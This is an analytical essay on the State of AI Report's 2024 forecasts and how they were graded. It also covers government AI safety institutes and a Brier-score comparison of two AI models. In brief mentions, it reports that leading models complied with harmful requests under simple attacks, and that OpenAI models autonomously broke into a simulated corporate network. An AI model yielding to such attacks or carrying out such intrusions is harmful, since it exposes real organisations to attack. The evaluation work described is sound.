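Britain announced the world's first AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the time of its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The US, Japan and Canada followed with smaller ones. The British institute's functions were to evaluate advanced models before release, carry out research and build expertise inside government, and coordinate with other countries. It agreed to develop tests with its American counterpart. It also released Inspect, a software framework for safety evaluations, with tests of knowledge, reasoning and the ability to act autonomously.

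None of this gave the institute a right to see any model, so each company decided for itself what to share. At Bletchley the main AI companies volunteered to "deepen" the British government's access. The countries present, including China, promised to cooperate on identifying risks, and at a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to make their rules work together. These commitments weren't binding. Anthropic provided Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and Google DeepMind provided some of its Gemini models. OpenAI promised the US institute early access to its next model. Britain's new government planned to turn the promises into law, but Benaich and Chalmers noted that the timetable was already slipping.

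This dependence on goodwill led to a dispute over whether the institute should concentrate on writing standards or running evaluations. Benaich and Chalmers thought it well placed to write standards. Writing them requires no secret access, and one good standard can apply to every company, including those that refuse to cooperate. An institute that relies on favours might also hesitate to embarrass the companies that grant them. In 2024 the British institute warned that leading labs' models would comply with harmful requests "under relatively simple attacks", but it didn't name the models.

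The case for evaluations is that nobody in 2024 knew what a good standard would contain. An institute learns which tests are informative by running them, and it can't attract capable researchers without giving them access to the best models. Standards also depend on companies' goodwill, because companies can ignore them unless they are backed by law. Running evaluations first was probably right, provided the institute eventually turned what it learned into standards.

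### New names and a 2026 test

In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and directed it towards crime and national security, and away from bias and free speech. In June the US renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gave it a similar emphasis on security and asked it to assess foreign models. That September the American centre published an evaluation that found DeepSeek's models less capable and less secure than American ones. The centre could test the models without DeepSeek's cooperation because anyone can download the weights.

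Government testing now produces much more specific results. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reported that both of these OpenAI models broke into the institute's most difficult simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so a real company might be harder to attack. The institute concluded that the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the models' hacking ability.

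The institute ran these tests with the models' safeguards off, which almost certainly required OpenAI's help. Britain still does not have the law promised in 2024. Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants international principles before a dedicated British bill.

### The "vibe shift"

Benaich and Chalmers also claimed there had been a "major vibe shift" from safety to acceleration. Their slide contrasts company leaders' warnings about AI in 2023 with the same companies' promotion of their apps in 2024. The next slide traces the backlash to OpenAI's leadership crisis. The board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but employees and Microsoft got him reinstated. The safety researcher Jan Leike and co-founder Ilya Sutskever later left.

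This evidence is weak. OpenAI launched ChatGPT before the warnings of 2023, and an executive can believe that AI is dangerous and still sell it. Leike joined Anthropic and Sutskever founded a company called Safe Superintelligence, so their departures don't show that either man had stopped caring about safety.

The deck's slides on politics cover the California governor's veto of SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large models, and France's plan to call the next summit the "AI Action Summit" and focus on AI's benefits. They also cover the Republican platform's promise to repeal President Biden's executive order, which required developers of the largest models to share their safety tests with the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, and within six months the British and American AI safety institutes had both dropped "safety" from their names.

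By autumn 2026 the public mood had changed again. The Center for AI Safety described a surge of attention after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction (*AISN #81*, September 2026). Axios reported that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, November 2026). Transformer reported that campaign groups that favour AI safety did well in the November US elections, though AI seems to have decided few votes (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, November 2026).

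Concern about safety has returned among voters and the labs' own employees. But the 2024 claim was mainly about the companies' actions, which have changed less. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, but neither had committed to stopping. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, November 2026) described the company's stock market debut five days before the Axios story, and its new shareholders will expect sales to keep growing.

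## The ten forecasts for 2025 and how they were graded

The "vibe shift" is hard to check because it has no threshold or deadline. Benaich and Chalmers ended the deck with ten more precise forecasts for the twelve months to October 2025, and Benaich's team graded them in the next edition. The team counted five hits, two partial hits and three misses, a score of 50% counting only full hits, or 60% with half credit for partial ones.

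The grades and evidence below come from State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), the series' online scorecard. The table shortens the forecasts slightly, and its last column gives the grade that the evidence supports.

| | Forecast | Official grade | Stated evidence | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A sovereign state puts $10 billion or more into a large US AI lab, triggering a national security review | Partial | Gulf projects were infrastructure partnerships, not direct investments in labs | Miss: no such investment or review |
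| 2 | Someone with no coding ability creates an app or website, alone, that goes viral | Hit | Formula Bot had 100,000 visitors overnight and made $30,000 in three months | Miss on this evidence, which dates from 2022 |
| 3 | Frontier labs meaningfully change how they collect data once court cases begin reaching trial | Hit | Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors; OpenAI's paid content deals | Partial at best: payments don't show changed collection |
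| 4 | Early implementation of the EU AI Act is softer than expected because lawmakers fear they overreached | Partial | The Commission phased in duties and relied first on a voluntary code | Partial: the main delay came in 2026 |
| 5 | An open-source rival to o1 beats it across a range of reasoning benchmarks | Hit | DeepSeek-R1 beat o1 on three tests | Generous hit: R1 won each by less than a point |
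| 6 | Challengers make no meaningful dent in Nvidia's market position | Hit | Nvidia remained dominant | Hit, but an easy one |
| 7 | Investment in humanoid robots trails off as companies struggle to find a market | Miss | Investment rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion | Miss |
| 8 | Strong results from Apple's research speed up the move to personal AI that runs on the device | Miss | Apple's research did not drive the trend | Partial under the site's own definition |
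| 9 | A major machine-learning conference or workshop accepts a paper by an AI Scientist | Hit | An ICLR workshop accepted one | Hit, with a caveat about "accepted" |
| 10 | A video game based on generative AI becomes a breakout success | Miss | "Not yet" | Miss |

### Formula Bot and the other doubtful grades

Formula Bot is a website that turns a plain-English request into a spreadsheet formula. David Bressler, who worked in marketing analytics and couldn't program, made it with Bubble, a tool for building apps without code. To count as a hit, it had to go viral after 10 October 2024.

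The site went viral more than two years too early to count. Meek (2022), in *Game-changer for Excel*, recommended it on 31 July 2022, when visitors had already used it to generate almost 322,000 formulas. In Indie Hackers' *Leveraging no code and influencers to hit $3k MRR in 2 months*, Bressler says he built a first version in July and posted it on Reddit to find a few testers, and then a TikTok account with 4.5 million followers picked it up. The scorecard's exact figures, 100,000 visitors and $30,000, appear in No Code MBA's *No code success story* (2023), a page last updated 13 months before the forecast. Bubble (2025) puts the start in 2023, but Meek's article shows the site was already in use in 2022, and even 2023 would be too early.

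The site arguably kept growing, since Bubble reported in April 2025 that the site had a million users. But by then Bressler had two developers working on it for about 20 hours a week, so he was no longer building it "solely" by himself. Some other app may well have made the forecast come true, as AI coding tools improved a lot that year, but Benaich's team hasn't named one.

The sovereign-investment forecast had two conditions, and neither was met. The scorecard cites HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, and a Stargate data-centre project in the United Arab Emirates, but notes that these were not direct investments in labs. It mentions no security review. State of AI Report defines a partial as a forecast that was "directionally right but failed a specific condition", and Gulf money did become more important to American AI. That is the best argument for half a point, but the forecast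 was interesting only because of its specific conditions.

This grade may also have changed since October 2025. A review from that month, *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* (2025), lists both the sovereign and EU forecasts as "No", while the scorecard now lists both as partials. Air Street Press (2025) announced a score of 5/10, which fits either version. The reviewer may have simplified the grades, or someone may have raised them later, despite the promise on the site never to revise a verdict quietly. The reviewer thought the grading "tough but fair", and quoted the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thought the team could have claimed seven or eight.

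Anthropic's settlement did happen in time, but it pays for something the company had already done. The $1.5 billion cost might well push labs towards licensed data, but the scorecard gives no example of a lab that collected data differently afterwards. OpenAI's paid partnerships don't show a change either, because the company was already paying for content before Benaich and Chalmers predicted one. The same scorecard counts a 2022 forecast as a hit because OpenAI had licensed training data from Shutterstock for six years.

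### What the ICLR workshop accepted

The AI Scientist-v2 is Sakana AI's system for carrying out machine-learning research. The company's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) describes the experiment behind the forecast graded as correct. Humans gave the system a broad topic. It then proposed hypotheses, wrote and ran the code, analysed the results and wrote complete papers, and the humans picked the three they thought were best.

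Sakana AI submitted three AI-written papers to a workshop at ICLR, one of the three leading machine-learning conferences, with the organisers' permission. The reviewers knew that three of the 43 submissions came from an AI, but not which three. Two of the AI's papers scored too low to be accepted. The third, which reported a failed attempt to make neural networks generalise better, received scores of 6, 7 and 6. According to Sakana AI, it scored higher than 55% of the human-written papers.

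Sakana then withdrew the paper, as agreed before the review began, because researchers had not yet decided whether AI-generated papers belong in the same venues as human ones. The organisers therefore skipped the final check, at which they could still have rejected it, so "accepted" is a little too strong. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* describes the paper more accurately than the scorecard does, as one that cleared the review threshold before its withdrawal.

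Counting the forecast as a hit is still reasonable because it explicitly allowed a workshop, but that was an easy standard to meet. Such workshops accept 60–70% of submissions, compared with 20–30% for the main conferences, and Sakana's researchers judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main ICLR conference.

### The EU AI Act after the deadline

The EU forecast looks better now than it did in October 2025. The evidence then was thin, since the Act's obligations had staggered deadlines from the beginning.

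The bigger change came in 2026, when the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, dates the law's adoption to 29 May. That is probably too early, because EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June. The amendment delayed the rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

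Lawmakers were partly worried that they had overreached, but the technical standards that companies were meant to use to show compliance also weren't ready. The European standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

A delay also isn't quite the same as softer rules. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly delayed the rules. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* adds that the amendment simplified some duties for smaller organisations but extended the restrictions on harmful uses, including non-consensual sexual deepfakes. A grade of "partial" seems right, because the delay supports the forecast's direction but came after its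 deadline.

### Humanoid robots, Apple and a revised total

Benaich and Chalmers expected investors to lose interest in humanoid robots because the machines were expensive, were hard to integrate and had few paying customers. Investment instead more than doubled, from $1.4 billion in 2024 to $3 billion in 2025. State of AI Report's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* attributes much of the increase to one company, Figure, which raised over $1 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of $39 billion, up from $2.6 billion nineteen months earlier. Without that round, the 2025 total would still have been nearly $2 billion, so the forecast would have failed anyway.

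The post-mortem gives a good explanation for the error: the forecast treated whether the robots would sell and whether investors would keep funding them as one question. Investors didn't need to see sales first because they were buying a chance to own part of a huge future market. The post-mortem also cites "narrative gravity", but this is less helpful because it mostly restates that investors were enthusiastic. The doubts about sales may still prove correct.

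The Apple forecast was graded a miss, but it should have earned half a point, because the site's definition of a partial specifically includes the right trend through the wrong actor. AI that runs on personal devices did gain momentum, but small open-weight models drove it, along with new chips. In January 2026 Apple agreed to pay Google about $1 billion a year for a Gemini model to power its assistant, Siri. State of AI Report's *Why We Were Wrong About Apple* describes the error as "right trend, wrong protagonist".

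Each forecast is worth ten percentage points, so a few changed grades can noticeably alter the score. The official score is 60%, from five hits and two partial hits that count as half each. If the no-code and sovereign-investment forecasts are graded as misses, the score falls to 45%. Grading the Apple forecast as a partial hit would then raise it to 50%, and downgrading the data-collection forecast from a hit to a partial hit would return it to 45%.

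### The same leniency a year earlier

The 2024 deck also graded the ten forecasts from 2023, again with five hits, two partials and three misses. Some of those hits were fair. For example, regulators investigated Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and global AI governance remained mostly voluntary.

One forecast said that an AI-generated song would reach the top 10 of the Billboard Hot 100, the main US singles chart, or Spotify's top hits of 2024. Benaich and Chalmers marked this "YES", but the song they cited reached number 27 in Germany, which met neither condition. They also wrote that "Heart on My Sleeve" had already done it the year before. That song came out in April 2023, six months before the forecast, so it couldn't confirm a prediction about the following year.

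Another hit depends on a change of wording. A play-money prediction market on Manifold, *Will a large AI company (e.g. OpenAI) acquire an inference-focused AI chip*, records the original forecast that a large AI company "acquires" a maker of inference chips. The 2024 deck changed this to "acquires or builds". The evidence was that Sam Altman was reportedly raising money for chips and that Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were improving their own. None of this was an acquisition, and Google had been designing its own AI chips for years, so the new wording was true before the forecasting period started.

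To its credit, State of AI Report says in a note on the scorecard that the deck broadened the forecast. But the scorecard prints the broader version as the forecast itself, even though State of AI Report says elsewhere on the site that "the original wording is never edited after publication".

Benaich and Chalmers also gave partial credit to the forecast that regulators would investigate a generative AI company over misuse in the 2024 US election. Their evidence was "Not yet, but there's still time". If the song, chip and election forecasts are counted as misses, the score for the 2023 forecasts falls from 60% to 35%.

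In 2021, the team forecast that a small image-recognition model would match the best score of the time, 90.88%, with a tenth of the parameters. The team called the forecast a hit, although Google's MaxViT scored 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters.

### How good is the overall record?

Benaich's teams have graded 69 forecasts since the first edition, marking 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. The success rate is 48%, or 57% if partly correct forecasts get half credit.

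| Edition | Score with half credit | Hits | Partials | Misses | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44% | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 2019 | 75% | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2020 | 69% | 5 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 2021 | 50% | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 2022 | 61% | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 2023 | 60% | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 2024 | 60% | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 2025 | 45% | 2 | 5 | 3 | 10 |

Each edition has so few forecasts that luck alone can easily move a year's score by 15 points, so the differences between years mean little. Changing the six generous grades to misses and giving the Apple forecast its half point would lower the overall score from 57% to 51%.

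State of AI Report argues that its score of 51% or 57% shouldn't be compared with a coin flip, because most of its forecasts are about unlikely events, such as a particular deal collapsing within a year. Predicting that nothing unusual happens, in its words, "would score well and say nothing". This is a good defence of many of the forecasts, but three of the hits were predictions of that kind: that Nvidia would keep its position, a 2023 forecast that progress on global governance would be limited, and a 2019 forecast that self-driving cars would remain mostly in research and development.

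People also disagree about which forecasts were hard. *The Calls We Got Right* presents the o1 forecast as the best in the series, judged by difficulty, but the reviewer in *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* called it easy. In *The Year AI Went Industrial* (2025), The Batch said that about half of the 2024 forecasts had come true "more or less". It considered most of the ten new forecasts "matters of course", while the reviewer thought they were aggressive. Only two of the ten fully came true, so The Batch was probably wrong.

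Stated probabilities would make these arguments much easier to settle. The usual way to mark them is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability p that someone gave each event and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. On the Nvidia forecast, a person who said 95% would score 0.0025 and one who said 60% would score 0.16, but both forecasts would count equally toward a hit rate. Easy questions improve Brier scores as well as hit rates, so the fairest test compares several forecasters on the same questions.

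The reviewer happened to make such a test possible by asking two AI models, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, for probabilities on the 2025 edition's forecasts. Five of the ten later received a clear hit or miss:

| Forecast | Grade | GPT-5 Pro | Squared gap | Claude Sonnet | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents make over 5% of a major retailer's online sales, and advertising spending on agents hits $5 billion | Miss | 18% | 0.032 | 8% | 0.006 |
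| A major lab returns to open-sourcing frontier models to please the US government | Hit | 22% | 0.608 | 25% | 0.563 |
| A game generated in real time is the year's most watched on Twitch | Miss | 14% | 0.020 | 3% | 0.001 |
| "AI neutrality" becomes a foreign policy doctrine | Miss | 25% | 0.063 | 20% | 0.040 |
| A Chinese lab takes the lead on a major leaderboard | Hit | 74% | 0.068 | 60% | 0.160 |
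| **Brier score** | | | **0.158** | | **0.154** |

Both models scored better than 0.25, with Claude Sonnet very slightly ahead. But most of each model's penalty comes from the open-source forecast, and that grade is doubtful. The scorecard's evidence is new open models from Nvidia and Poolside and a promise from Reflection. Poolside is in Air Street's own portfolio. The reviewer would have counted at most five labs as "major". If the forecast is graded as a miss instead, GPT-5 Pro scores 0.046 and Claude Sonnet 0.054, which puts GPT-5 Pro ahead.

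Forecasts with probabilities therefore still need an independent grader. Prediction markets haven't supplied one here, because the creator of Manifold's *10 x State of AI Report 2024 Predictions about 2025* promised to follow the team's own rulings. Partly correct forecasts are an even bigger difficulty, because the result depends on how they are counted. GPT-5 Pro's forecast was that about 3.1 of the 2025 edition's ten predictions would come true. Benaich's team recorded two full hits, which is below that figure, but half credit for the partial hits raises the score to 4.5, which is above it.
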